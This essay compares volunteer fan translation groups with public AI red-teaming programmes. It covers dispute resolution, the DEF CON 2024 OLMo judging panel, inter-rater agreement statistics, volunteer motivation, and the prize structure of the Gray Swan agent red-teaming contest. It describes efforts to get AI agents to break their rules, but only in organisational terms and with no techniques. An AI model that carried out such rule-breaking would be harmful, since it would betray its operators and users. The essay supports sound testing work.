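Review works well on mistakes that everyone recognises once someone points them out. Other disagreements remain after review, and a group needs some way to settle them. Fan translators argue mostly about which translation is right, who may work on a title, who gets the credit, and whether a member has done the promised work. Usually a leader decides, a norm covers the case, one group asks another for permission, or the group expels someone. If the dispute still isn't settled, members may leave and start a rival group.

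Organisers of AI tests have similar arguments and one more, about whether the behaviour a volunteer found is a failure at all.

### Arguments about the translation

Lindgren (2013), in *Sub*culture*, analysed 13,366 posts from two forums where people share subtitle files. In one thread, participants tried to work out a scene in the Thai film *The Love of Siam*. A character starts to ask whether he is different from other people, then trails off into "umm" and "err". One of the people who worked on the English subtitles admitted they had no idea what the scene meant. Another participant replayed it and decided that the subtitles had translated the hesitation accurately. A viewer from China thought the character was hinting that he might be gay and that his friend had missed the hint, but someone else suspected that the friend had understood.

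Fan translators could replay a scene to settle disputes about a line's wording, but not about its meaning. They didn't have to agree on the meaning, because a forum can offer several subtitle files for the same film.

A group has to choose one version of each episode to publish, so it usually lets one person decide. Massidda's *The Italian Fansubbing Phenomenon* reports that the two main Italian groups, ItaSA and Subsfactory, give each programme a reviser who merges the translators' parts and makes them consistent. Written guidelines settle smaller matters, such as accents and punctuation, in advance.

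A reviser can't settle a disagreement about what a good translation is. Subsfactory puts accuracy before speed and claims to stay closer to the original, while ItaSA tries to publish first and gives its translators more freedom. Massidda, who spent three years in regular contact with both, describes an intense rivalry. The only evidence of an earlier partnership is a rumour that they worked together briefly in 2006, which is too little to show that they split from a single group. Having two groups at least lets viewers choose the approach they prefer.

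### Claims, credit and unfinished work

The Burrow won't subtitle a programme that another group has already chosen. *Fansubbing from Spanish to Chinese* describes this rule as unwritten but widely accepted. The Spanish-language scanlators have a similar rule in their code of ethics, and they also remove a manga from their site if a publisher later releases it in Spanish. According to Valero Porras and Cassany, the managers sometimes arrange joint projects with other groups, so two groups that want the same title can work together instead of competing for it.

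Lindgren found a looser system among Arabic translators on one of the forums. They announced the films they were working on in a shared thread so that others could choose different ones, but the person who proposed the thread did not object to duplicate translations. One translator had started on *The Duchess* but stopped after seeing that somebody else had made a great version.

An exclusive claim prevents more duplicated work than an announcement, but it lets a slow group stop a faster group from translating a title. Announcements look better suited to red-teaming, where organisers can use the overlap between searches to estimate how many problems remain undiscovered.

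Norms about credit are harder to enforce. The Spanish-language scanlators add a credits sheet to each manga, which must also name any group whose translation they worked from. The Burrow credits its members on screen, but another group used its subtitles for a very popular film without permission. A seller on the shopping site Taobao also recorded its episodes and sold them on DVD. Fansubbers would struggle to take these cases to court because they usually lack the copyright owner's permission themselves.

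Fan translation communities rely mainly on disapproval to enforce their norms. Lindgren quotes forum users who were furious with people for reposting subtitles without credit or uploading them to streaming sites. One defended the wishes of a subtitler called Rollins, whom they admitted they had never met or messaged. Such support from strangers may discourage people who care about their reputation on the forum, but it won't do much to stop someone selling DVDs.

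It is usually easier to establish whether a member has done the work, because missed deadlines are on record. The Spanish-language scanlators tell a manager when they have exams or a holiday, and the manager gives them less to do. Members who repeatedly fail to do their tasks, or who hold up everyone else's, are "fired" or invited to leave. On the subtitle forums, the offence was often uploading machine translations that made no sense. When one user complained about a batch of Danish files, a moderator told them to rate such files "fake" and said that the site eventually banned people who kept uploading them. In both cases, people got a warning or a second chance before they were removed.

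### Rule by leaders

A leader can settle a dispute in minutes, which matters when viewers expect an episode that night. The decision also gives everyone the same version to work from, even if that version is wrong.

However, the person with the most authority may not know the most about the question. The Burrow's administrator specialized in the technical work and knew little about Spanish-speaking countries. The group reduced this problem by assigning tasks according to members' skills, but the administrator would have been poorly equipped to judge any quarrel about a Spanish idiom that reached that level. None of the studies of these groups describes a formal way to appeal a leader's decision.

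Getting rid of formal leaders doesn't necessarily help. Rong cites Kreiss, Finn and Turner's argument that when a project has no formal rules, charismatic individuals decide who joins and who has to leave. That argument is about online collaboration in general, but Lindgren's figures suggest how a few people can come to dominate a forum. In a sample of 3,553 posts by 656 users, 70% of the users posted only once, and the most active 1% wrote a quarter of the posts. Meng and Wu (2013), in *Commons/commodity*, also conclude that power relations within and between Chinese subtitle groups influence how they work. If a rule is written down, ordinary members can at least point to it when a leader ignores it.

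### The closure of ROMhacking.net

The risks of relying on one leader became clear in August 2024, when the founder of ROMhacking.net closed the site to new work after almost 20 years. It was the main place to publish ROM hacks, which are altered digital copies of game cartridges, often made to translate Japanese games that never came out abroad.

The founder, who uses the name Nightcrawler, gave his reasons for closing the site in a statement that Time Extension's *ROMHacking.net Is Closing Down After 20 Years* (2024) quotes. He described endless queues and messages, growing legal pressure over copyright, and bots that abused the site. He had looked for a successor but found none. When he began winding the site down in late 2023, an internal group offered to take it over, and he transferred the downloads to them. According to his statement, he then discovered that members of the group had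 given out his personal details and plotted to cut him out. After talking to his family, he ended the handover immediately.

Other people involved with the site gave a different account. Gideon Zhi, a prolific ROM hacker, sympathised with the exhaustion of the founder, Nightcrawler, but said Nightcrawler had refused nearly all offers of help for a decade. PC Gamer's *Founder takes down the Nexus Mods of romhacking after 20 years* reports Zhi saying that the original plan was to switch the site off without an archive or a handover, and that the requirements for a successor, which included a recent donation, were unrealistic. Gizmodo's *A 20-Year-Old Rom Site Is Shutting Down* quotes him calling Nightcrawler "a single point of failure". Zhi said frustrated staff had complained about Nightcrawler in private but had never threatened him or published his personal details.

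An administrator of the site's chat server also rejected those allegations, but said the server's staff had been considering a break with the site and its owner. That gives some support to Nightcrawler's belief that people were planning to go on without him, but not to the more serious accusations, which remain unproven.

The two sides agree on some basic facts. Nightcrawler was overworked, other people offered to take over, and he had the power to end the handover. Because no procedure existed for replacing him or bringing in someone both sides trusted, the outcome depended on whether a tired founder and a frustrated staff could get along, and they couldn't.

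### When leaving is cheap

The staff could still leave, and within weeks former staff and other helpers had opened an early, read-only version of a new site, ROMhack.ing. According to Retro Handhelds (2024), the new site relied partly on the Internet Archive, where Nightcrawler had uploaded the old site's database and files. One of its stated aims was to let community members run and maintain it. It was still active in November 2025, when Read Only Memo (2025) reported a redesign.

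The founder's last act as administrator was to leave an archive, which made it much easier for his opponents to leave. If he had switched the site off without one, as Zhi said he first intended, they would have had to collect 20 years of work from whoever had kept copies. Even with the archive, they lost the old site's name and user accounts, and regular visitors had to learn where to go.

Fansubbers can usually leave a group easily. A subtitle file is small, many people already have a copy, and a translator who quits can start on next week's episode with a few friends. The threat of leaving also gives members some influence over a leader who won't listen. But each new group divides the available editors and viewers further, and people who leave at the first quarrel don't learn how to resolve disputes.

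Copying a project's work is harder in AI testing than in fan translation. A subtitle archive can be public, but a collection of successful attacks may be dangerous to publish, so volunteers who fall out with an organiser may have to leave their work behind. An outside body could hold a second copy under agreed conditions. While everyone is still on good terms, the organiser should also name a successor and give at least two people control of the accounts.

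Anyone can download an open model such as OLMo and keep testing it without the organiser, but the owner of a closed model can cut off volunteers' access. Volunteers testing a closed model therefore have more reason to care how fairly the owner judges their reports.

### Who judged the reports at DEF CON

The 2024 challenge at DEF CON gave most of this power to OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI. McGregor and colleagues explain that the panel judging the reports came from the institute and its partner on safety, the UL Research Institutes. Its members had backgrounds in AI research, computer security and law, among other subjects. Volunteer ombudspeople took the participants' side in discussions with the panel and helped participants improve rejected reports.

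Participants had to contradict OLMo's documentation, known as a model card, which the organisers had deliberately made too ambitious so that there would be something to disprove. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, won the prize for the best single submission. He recalls a claim that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One bad answer can't disprove that, because the claim allows for one in twenty.

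Suppose a participant asks 20 such questions and the model answers two of them, a refusal rate of 90%. A model that really refuses 95% of the time would do at least that badly in about 26% of such tests. If the model answers 10 out of 100, the refusal rate is the same, but the chance of a 95% model doing that badly falls to about 3%. The panel wanted hundreds of samples for its highest awards.

Even a reliable figure can be disputed. Shea-Blymyer asks whether the developer should change the card if the model refuses only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people. The overall claim might still be true. A participant who tried 100 questions on each of 40 groups would expect about one group to score that low by chance, even if the model met the 95% standard for all of them. So the panel would need to know how many groups the participant had tried before reporting the worst.

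Shea-Blymyer's winning report was about a gap in the model card, which didn't mention legal advice even though OLMo readily gave it, got some of it wrong and made up legal documents. He first submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each one succeeded. The panel replied that the report had great potential but needed 20 prompts, so he wrote 12 more. The panel asked for revisions, as an editor would, instead of just ruling on the first draft, and this seems to have produced a much better report.

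The developer then added a warning on the card that OLMo might accidentally give professional advice and could not replace a qualified professional. McGregor and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case and add that another document, which the participants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice. The panel could have rejected the report on that ground, but it was fairer to judge people by the document they had been given.

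Amending the card is convenient for a developer because it resolves the conflict without changing the model. McGregor and colleagues believe the new warning makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistake of lawyers who cited invented cases in court filings, but they give no evidence that such users read model cards. They also discuss a stricter approach, in which the developer lists the uses it has shown to be safe and people assume everything else is unsupported. They think the best solution probably combines such a list with warnings about known dangers.

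The panel could not settle several disputes by consulting the card. Whether a response was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted the information, which the panel couldn't know. Some content, including certain depictions of religious figures, is taboo or illegal in one place and celebrated in another. The panel looked up whether a chemical formula was for a dangerous substance and consulted legal experts about legal reports. McGregor and colleagues admit that they could judge every submission partly because the hackers had similar backgrounds, and they expect reports from a wider public to need more specialised knowledge.

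Language showed the panel's limits most clearly. On the second day, the organisers began requiring submissions in English because the judges had struggled with languages such as Japanese and Korean. That made the judging more reliable but excluded failures that appear only in other languages, which the Singapore challenge suggests can be serious. McGregor and colleagues advise a developer that can't judge reports about a particular use to consider prohibiting that use. A developer that applied this advice to languages would have to tell Korean speakers not to rely on the model, which few companies would want to do.

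The panel paid out most of the prize fund, so it doesn't seem to have rejected reports to save money. But its members wrote the main account of its decisions. Outside judges could have tested its fairness by reviewing a random sample of accepted and rejected reports without seeing the original verdicts.

### How far two judges agree

Organisers who run such a test need to measure agreement. The obvious measure, the percentage of cases on which two judges give the same verdict, can be very misleading when harmful outputs are rare. Suppose two judges read the same 100 outputs. Each calls 10 harmful, and they agree on 90 of the 100.

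| | Judge B: harmful | Judge B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Judge A: safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The 90% agreement comes mostly from outputs that both judges considered safe. They agree on only five of the 15 outputs that at least one of them called harmful.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

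kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two judges each labeled a random 10% of the outputs harmful and the rest safe, both would call an output harmful 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and safe 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82% of the time by chance. With observed agreement of 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

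If two judges each called 10 of 100 outputs harmful but never chose the same one, they would still agree on 80% of the outputs. Their kappa would be about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

Because the judges in the table disagree, half the submissions that one accepted would have failed if they had gone to the other. If each of the 100 outputs came from a separate attack, requiring both judges' approval for a break would give an attack success rate of 5%, while requiring only one would give 15%. Each judge alone would report 10%, so a developer who compared only their totals would miss the disagreement.

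Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on the share of outputs judged harmful even when raw agreement stays the same. If each judge called half the outputs harmful and they still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Organisers therefore shouldn't compare kappas from two tests with very different shares of harmful outputs, and they should publish the full table alongside the kappa value.

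The organisers at DEF CON couldn't easily have made such a table, because the software didn't let participants label each output as safe or unsafe. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of labelling the most valuable feature they could add. Organisers could then see which outputs a participant and a judge disagreed about, instead of arguing over a whole report.

### When disagreement isn't a mistake

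A low kappa shows that judges disagree, but not why. According to CSET's (2024) account of the same event, decisions about what counts as a failure or harm are often "deeply subjective". The right remedy depends on whether the judges have made mistakes, lack information or hold different values.

Careless mistakes are the easiest to deal with. An organiser can check for them by giving judges some of the same outputs again a week later, in a different order. Someone who often reverses their own verdicts is probably tired, careless or working from an unclear rule. Adding judges helps in this case. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time.

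When judges disagree because some of them lack information, the organiser should explain what they are missing and ask everyone again. For example, if only one judge knows that a phrase is a slur, outvoting that judge would make the result worse. When the verdict depends on the user's purpose, the rules should specify which user the judges should imagine, such as a worried parent or someone who has said they want to hurt a neighbour.

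If judges remain consistent and still disagree once they have the same facts, they probably hold different values. Voting patterns can help to confirm this. Suppose a panel has five judges from each of two countries, and five of the ten call an output harmful. If votes were unrelated to country, the chance that all five came from the same country would be less than 1%. One such split could still be luck, particularly in a test with hundreds of outputs, but many of them would suggest that people in the two countries differ on what counts as harmful.

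A majority vote doesn't resolve a difference in values. If seven judges came from one country and three from another, the seven would win every time they voted together, and the published result would look like a fact about the model. Organisers should report the split and who was on each side. The developer still has to choose how the model will behave, and can sometimes choose differently for different countries, especially where the laws differ.

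A written policy can make later disputes easier to settle. Once a model card specifies whether the model will depict a religious figure, judges only need to check whether it did. People then argue over values when the card is written, so those affected by the result should have a say before testing begins. At DEF CON, participants could get the card changed by proving that the model's behavior contradicted it, but the developer wrote both the original and the amendment.

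## Why unpaid volunteers join, stay and leave

Many people leave fan translation groups because they lose interest rather than after a quarrel. Nobody pays them, so they then have little reason to carry on. Organisers of volunteer AI tests therefore need to know what keeps people after the novelty wears off, which may differ from what attracted them.

### From English practice to friendship

Most of Wu's interviewees joined Ragbear to practise English, but that motive doesn't last long, partly because volunteers must already know English well to pass the entry test. One interviewee came to think that Chinese mattered more, since a subtitle has to be concise and still get the meaning across.

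Pride kept some people going. Translators told their friends about the work, and the friends admired their English. A well-translated joke could spread online as a meme, and the more experienced members saw this as an accomplishment. But most long-serving members stayed for the company. People who worked on the same series discussed the plot as well as the deadline. Members called themselves part of "the Ragbear family", celebrated each other's birthdays, made a magazine every year and kept track of people who had left. Some met in person, and a few became couples.

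*Case Study*, a web page on fansubbing as insecure work, summarises research that the anthropologist Mizuko Ito published in 2012. All the fansubbers Ito asked mentioned some wish to contribute to the fan community. They also wanted to learn, belong and have status. People explaining why they work for free may put the generous reason first.

An anonymous fansubber gave a less flattering account in *Interview With The Fansubber* (Bertschy, 2008), saying that group members lose interest if fans stop downloading their episodes and chatting about them, and that only a handful would carry on without an audience. The two accounts are compatible, because downloads and thanks are how fansubbers know that they have contributed something.

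More convenient distribution can take that feedback away. Fans once visited a group's chat channel to get its episodes. BitTorrent let them download the files without meeting anyone. The fansubber told Bertschy that BitTorrent was a "lifesaver" for distribution but that the loss of community was disheartening. The group had begun releasing one series only through its channel. An AI testing programme that collects submissions through a web form and never replies would have the same problem from the start.

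### When the work stops being fun

Several senior members left Ragbear, or "retired" as they called it, during the year Wu spent there. One told Wu that translating had stopped being fun: "It is more like a burden now, so I need to get away." Two people in Wu's earlier interviews who described themselves as retired or semi-retired also gave loss of interest as a reason.

Translators could turn down a job when they were busy, and group leaders knew not to push them. Editors had less freedom. One editor might find the translators, download the video, merge and correct the translations, and help publish the result. The man who once edited for twelve hours straight told Wu that anyone who wanted his job could have it, but asked whether they could handle it. He sounded proud as well as tired. An editor may keep working out of pride long after a translator would have stopped, and when he leaves,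 the group loses someone who did several jobs.

Experienced translators are also hard to replace. One group leader said he would rather have one experienced translator than three inexperienced ones, and Wu estimates that translators need one to six months to become experienced. This gave experienced translators some power over their leaders, who sometimes had to persuade them to accept work while newcomers were asking for it.

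### Why recruitment never stops

Ragbear took on at least twenty people a month, and fewer than half stayed. All of them had passed an entry test of their translation ability, but many did not finish a single translation during their first month, which was their probation. Passing the test therefore did not show that a recruit would do the work.

If a group's size is steady, a simple formula links it to recruitment:

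Group size = recruits who stay each month × average stay in months

If eight of Ragbear's twenty monthly recruits stay, and they remain for 18 months on average, the group would have 8 × 18 = 144 translators, close to the 150 or so that Wu reports. Wu didn't measure how long people stayed, so the 18 months is an assumption. The close match doesn't confirm it, since seven recruits staying 21 months would give 147.

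A group of 144 that loses one member in 18 each month needs eight new members a month to stay the same size. If it stopped recruiting and members kept leaving at the same rate, about 73 would remain after a year.

The table shows how the balance changes if members are equally likely to leave in any month.

| Recruits who stay each month | Average stay | Group size | Members with under six months' experience |
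|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 months | 144 | 42 |
| 10 | 18 months | 180 | 52 |
| 8 | 24 months | 192 | 43 |
| 4 | 36 months | 144 | 22 |

When volunteers stay longer, the group grows without adding many beginners. The groups in the first and last rows are the same size, but the one in the last row has half as many people to train each month and far more experienced members to train them.

Public AI testing events are at the opposite extreme, because nearly everyone is new and leaves after a weekend, taking what they learned with them. Even a standing programme would have trouble with short stays. To keep 60 testers when each stayed for three months, it would have to recruit 20 new people every month.

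### How long groups last

Whole groups also come and go. According to *Case Study*, a fansubber called Zalas told Ito that groups constantly died out and new ones replaced them, and that only a handful had lasted five years or more. Wu found that Chinese groups more than ten years old were quite rare.

Neither source gives an average lifespan, which would require counting the groups that started as well as those that survived. About a fifth of the scanlation groups in Fabretti's database were active, so most had stopped, but the database does not show how long they had lasted. A researcher could estimate the average by recording the dates of each group's first and last releases, including groups that failed.

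Individual fansubbers may also keep working for much longer than the groups they belong to. Former members of another large group, FR, founded Ragbear after top translators and editors fell out with FR's administrators. Organisers of AI tests could therefore learn more by following people from one event to the next than by counting how many programmes survive.

### Racing for attention

Groups that want an audience have a strong reason to hurry. The fansubber told Bertschy that the first group to release an episode almost always gets most of the downloads, and that viewers don't care about quality.

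Ragbear's translators compared same-day releases to war. They normally translated 200 lines in about two hours, but in extreme cases they took only one. That is 18 seconds a line, which leaves little time to look up a doubtful phrase or replay a scene.

Speed can bring a lot of prestige. For *Otaku Creations*, Rush spent five months among American fansubbers and found that the group Dattebayo owed much of its popularity to releasing DVD-quality episodes within 24 hours of their broadcast in Japan. Competition can also be fun. Bertschy's interviewee recalled that 11 or 12 groups had subtitled the series *Wolf's Rain*. The interviewee's group thought AnimeJunkies was giving fansubbers a bad name, and joined in to outdo it by making better subtitles faster. The interviewee credits the competition for AnimeJunkies' eventual disappearance, but this is a rival's account.

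As that story suggests, a race doesn't always lower quality. Wu thinks an emphasis on speed can do so, but Ragbear mostly rushed only popular American network series. None of these sources compares error counts in rushed and unhurried work. The clearer problem is that groups neglect other shows. Bertschy's interviewee guessed that new, popular shows made up 90% of what groups subtitled.

A few volunteers prefer neglected work. One fansubber in Rush's study, whom he calls Phebos, mostly subtitled older anime that American broadcasters had cut heavily. Phebos enjoyed presenting the shows in their original form, and expected that no company would ever find the subtitles worth paying for. Organisers of AI tests might find similar volunteers for unfashionable subjects, but they would probably have to seek them out.

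Volunteers also gain more prestige from work that viewers can see. Schules (2014), in *How to do things with fan subs*, studied the notes that some groups put at the top of the screen to explain jokes and Japanese customs. Viewers thanked one group, Rumbel, for the extra effort. Schules argues that such notes make a group look knowledgeable, and that leaving them out can make a group look less skilled, whether or not it is. Many of the fans who make this judgement are still learning Japanese.

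Timing subtitles earns much less admiration. A Ragbear member who did this job complained online that timers were like janitors, whose work is "never acknowledged unless something is dirty".

Competing to be first also loses its value when someone else can be faster. Noh describes in *Global Fandom* how groups that competed on speed struggled against fans who automatically copied episodes from streaming services. The remaining fansubbers now justify their work mainly by its quality.

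### What $171,800 bought

Money also gets people's attention. The largest well-documented example in AI testing is a contest that the company Gray Swan ran with the UK government's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (systems that can take actions as well as answer questions) to break their rules. The contest covered 22 models and 44 simulated situations, and about 62,000 attempts succeeded.

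The prizes came to $171,800, or about $2.77 per break. That is very cheap, but it excludes the cost of building the platform and judging the results. Many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, so the participants had fewer than 62,000 separate ideas.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the official rules, divided the money as follows.

| Prize | Amount | Share | How to earn it |
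|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboards | $86,000 | 50% | Make the most breaks; speed decides ties |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | 26% | Make any break, until a pool reaches its limit |
| First breaks | $25,800 | 15% | Be first to achieve all of a stage's targets on one model |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | 6% | Find harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses |
| Newcomers | $5,000 | 3% | Be among the first 50 new users to make a break |

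Most of the prize money rewarded volume or speed, and it was distributed very unevenly. According to Gray Swan (2025), 161 people won money, about 8% of those who took part. The top ten made 8,955 breaks, about 14% of the total, and won $53,712, or 31% of the money. The other 151 winners averaged about $780. Five people tied for first place with exactly 924 breaks each, which suggests they had run out of targets and were ranked only by speed.

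About 1,800 people received nothing. Some had probably earned something, but less than the $100 minimum payout. The rules carried smaller sums over to future contests, which gives people a modest reason to come back.

Average pay was also low, so for most participants the contest was closer to volunteering than to a job. If each attempt took one minute, participants worked 30,000 hours in total and earned about $5.70 an hour in prizes. One minute is a guess, but if attempts took longer, the hourly rate was even lower.

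They may still have cared about money, since people also buy lottery tickets that lose money on average. Some may have wanted a career, since the top ten also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the institute. Others may have enjoyed being around the other participants. One participant in an earlier Gray Swan contest was "constantly awed by the camaraderie" among people who were supposedly there for the bounty, though this is only one person's impression.

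### Whether prizes spoil the fun

Paying people for a task can weaken their own interest in it, which psychologists and economists call crowding out. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologist Edward Deci had students work on an enjoyable puzzle over three sessions. In the second session, he paid half of them for each puzzle they solved. Once the payments stopped, those students spent less of their free time on the puzzle than they had at the start, while the other students spent no less.

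That experiment had only 24 students. In 1999, Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined the results of 128 experiments and found that money and other tangible rewards generally reduced people's interest in a task if they expected the reward and had to do the task to get it. Praise tended to increase their interest. Other psychologists have disputed how broadly the finding about tangible rewards applies.

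Small payments may be especially unhelpful. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini sent Israeli school pupils out to collect money for charity. Pupils paid an amount equal to 1% of what they collected raised less than unpaid pupils. Those paid 10% raised more than the 1% group, but no more than the unpaid pupils. In the Gray Swan contest, a break could earn as little as $1, because up to 15,000 breaks shared each $15,000 pool.

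Some fansubbers dislike being paid. One Ragbear translator, who had also translated professionally, told Wu that the work "feels better as a volunteer". The group's founder told a journalist that people online called fansubbers heroes, and asked how they could face those people if they thought only about profit. These members take pride in working for free, so being paid could lessen that pride even if they needed the money.

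A prize contest differs in some ways, because participants know about the money from the beginning and many may have had no prior interest in red-teaming for it to weaken. People with scarce skills can earn money elsewhere, so an organiser who offers only thanks may never attract them. The $50 awards at DEF CON in 2024 also helped keep a frustrated security engineer involved.

Participants in the Gray Swan contest made about 900 attempts each, whereas those at DEF CON in 2023 averaged about eight conversations. The prizes probably explain some of that difference, but the Gray Swan participants also had a month while most people at DEF CON had 50 minutes.

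Crowding out could therefore do great harm to a standing project that depends on the same people for years. It should worry a developer less when the aim is an intense search before a product launch, because little is lost if the searchers are bored with the subject a month later.

Gray Swan may already have the data for a rough test of the effect. The first 50 new users to make a break won $100 each, and the next few narrowly missed the prize. The company kept the arena open after the contest, so it could compare how much unpaid testing each group did afterwards. Any difference would be hard to interpret, because the people who just missed out may have been disappointed and the sample would be only a few dozen people. The comparison would still be better evidence about AI testers than anyone seems to have published.

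### The work that rewards leave undone

The Gray Swan contest gave no extra points for breaking the same model in the same way twice. This sensibly discouraged near-copies, but it also meant that nobody earned anything by checking whether a failure happened reliably. Participants also had to keep their breaks private until 30 days after the event, so they couldn't check each other's work during the contest.

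The researchers did some of the checking afterwards. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that they used a stricter automated judge and then chose up to five good attacks for each combination of model and target behaviour. This left 4,700 attacks, or about $37 in prize money for each. The other breaks weren't necessarily bad, because the limit of five per combination allowed at most 4,840 attacks.

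Other rewards leave different gaps. Nobody has measured most of those below, but they follow fairly directly from what each reward encourages.

| Reward | Encourages | Likely to leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Being first | Fast work on popular targets | Rechecking, obscure subjects |
| Money for each break | Trying one idea on many models | Explaining a failure and finding out how often it occurs |
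| Public praise | Work the audience notices | Timing, formatting, record-keeping |
| Friendship | Staying with the group | Criticising friends' work, subjects that none of them like |
| Practice for a career | Learning new skills | Routine work by people who already have the skill |

An organiser can pay for some of the work that volunteers leave undone, as Gray Swan did by offering prizes for over-refusals, where a model refuses a harmless request. Over-refusals make a model less useful, but finding one makes a less interesting story than getting an AI agent to do something forbidden. The 20 participants who found the most over-refusals could each win $500, and each person's examples had to be meaningfully different from one another.

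Prizes can also reward creativity and persistence instead of speed, as Gray Swan promised to do for a small contest at DEF CON in 2025. It offered four $250 prizes for submissions that impressed its judges. Judging this way gives people time to develop an unusual idea, but they have to guess what the judges will like.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan argue that rewards do little harm to motivation when a task is boring, because people have little interest in it to lose. Organisers could therefore pay a fixed fee for rechecking and documentation, and leave the more enjoyable search to volunteers and prize hunters. Rechecking 500 randomly chosen breaks at $20 each would cost $10,000, as much as the over-refusal prizes, and would show what share of all the breaks were sound to within about four percentage points. The fee should be the same whether or not a break holds up, so that checkers have no reason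 to favour either answer.

### Keeping testers between contests

Contests offer people little to do once they end. In 2025, Gray Swan was trying to give them more to do with *Proving Ground*, which set four new practice challenges every Wednesday. Participants could try each one on several models and return to challenges they had missed. They got ten points for every break, and public profiles recorded their skills for possible employers. Gray Swan presented the practice as training for its prize contests but listed no prize money for the practice itself.

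The profile and regular schedule replace some of what a fan group gives its members, namely an on-screen credit and a habit of taking part. But a translator has to work with an editor and a timer to finish an episode, while a red-teamer can complete a week's challenges without speaking to anyone. Friendships, which kept people at Ragbear longest, are therefore less likely to form by accident.

Gray Swan also rewards "streaks" of taking part several weeks in a row, which people can build just by logging in and attempting challenges. Streaks may bring people back, but they measure attendance more than useful work. Someone with a 20-week streak might make one careless attempt in a busy week to keep it.

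The company had more than 6,600 community members by late 2025, but a total like that includes people who came once and never returned. A better measure would be the share of one month's testers who are still active three months later, which can't be calculated from the participant totals of separate contests. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a more specialised Gray Swan contest with 13 models and just over 400 participants. That turnout was about a fifth of the one in spring 2025, but CAISI doesn't report how many people took part in both contests.

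Testers can also move between organisers. For example, the security company CrowdStrike advertised a $100,000 contest, *Agents of Chaos*, for September 2026. Someone who drops out of one programme may therefore still be red-teaming elsewhere, much as a fansubber may keep subtitling after several of their groups have disbanded.

Ragbear made it easy to take a break. Translators could turn down work during a busy month, and the group stayed in touch with people who had retired, many of whom still thought of themselves as members. A streak discourages breaks, because someone who takes a month off has to start again from zero. That is a poor way to treat a good tester who is tired, especially if the work involves reading disturbing material.

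## Who profits from unpaid work and who bears its risks

Volunteers who enjoy the work may still get a bad deal if someone else makes money from it, or if it could leave them banned, prosecuted or distressed.

Scholars disagree about when unpaid online work counts as exploitation, and Rong (2015) describes two camps in *Hybridity within peer production*. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler argues that contributors to shared projects expect only satisfaction and company in return, and find meaning that industrial jobs denied them. The media theorist Tiziana Terranova argues that companies turn this free labour into something they can sell. Rong complains that the critics seldom examine particular projects, which leaves the dispute rather abstract.

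Cases are easier to examine if we define exploitation more narrowly, as gaining from volunteers' work on terms they did not accept or would reject if they knew the facts. To apply this definition, we need to know who gained, what the volunteers knew, and whether they would have continued if they had known the rest.

To test whether volunteers keep working because they don't know who profits, an organiser could tell a random half of new volunteers how much the project earned last year and who received the money. Suppose 60% of the uninformed half are still active after three months. If 58% of the informed half are too, ignorance isn't what keeps people working. If only 30% are, about half of those who stayed in the uninformed group would probably have left if they had known.

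The definition does miss some unfair deals. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a deal can be exploitative even if both sides agree to it and benefit, because one side takes an unfair share. A student who badly needs a reference might knowingly test a company's product without pay, and the narrower definition would not count this as exploitation.

### How YYeTs became a business

Chinese students in Canada founded YYeTs in 2004 as a non-profit group, with a slogan about making the world better by sharing. Liu traces how it came to need money. In 2009, a government campaign against piracy closed more than a hundred websites, and YYeTs announced that it would offer only subtitles and no videos. It also began translating university lectures, and the state newspaper *People's Daily* praised it for this work. But in August 2010 the authorities confiscated its server. The group moved to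 a server abroad and asked the public for money to buy equipment. That year, the streaming company Sohu hired it to subtitle the American series *Lost*.

In 2012, four other fansubbing groups, Sfileydy, FRM, TLF and Flyingfantasy, issued a joint statement accusing YYeTs of putting their subtitles into videos that carried advertisements without asking them. They demanded that YYeTs delete the links. They also stressed that they had made no money and that anyone who used subtitles commercially would have to bear the consequences, so the statement served as a legal disclaimer as well as a protest.

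YYeTs replied that its servers and bandwidth cost far more than the advertising brought in, and that donations from members made up the difference. This is a poor answer to the four groups, because their translators had released the subtitles on the condition that nobody profited from them, and YYeTs used them to raise money anyway. It is a better answer to the charge that YYeTs exploited its own translators, since money spent on servers kept their project going. Liu gives no financial accounts that would show whether the claim was true.

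In October 2014, the Motion Picture Association of America named YYeTs as a source of piracy, and the group took its site down the next month. The group returned in February 2015 with investors and two sites. New managers ran one as a social network for fans of foreign television, while the old team kept making subtitles and sharing them on the other. The two sides split in 2017 because their values differed too much.

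The old team then split in 2020. Its subtitlers, unhappy with the advertising and growing commercialisation, left the site's operators and set up their own site. This is the best evidence of what the volunteers would accept, because they knew the new terms and rejected them. Liu doesn't report how many left or how long they had put up with the advertisements first.

### The arrests and the sentence

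In February 2021, the Shanghai police announced that they had arrested 14 people who ran YYeTs. They said the site held more than 20,000 pirated works, had over eight million registered users, and had taken in more than 16 million yuan from membership fees and advertising. The figures in the later court case were different, including 32,824 works and illegal income of over 12 million yuan ($1.87 million) since 2018. The founder, Liang Yongping, pleaded guilty and received three and a half years in prison and a fine of 1.5 million yuan.

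An income of 12 million yuan over about three years is roughly $620,000 a year, a modest sum for a site with millions of users. The site also had to pay for its servers out of that income. The volunteers' work brought in money, but these figures don't show that anybody got rich from it.

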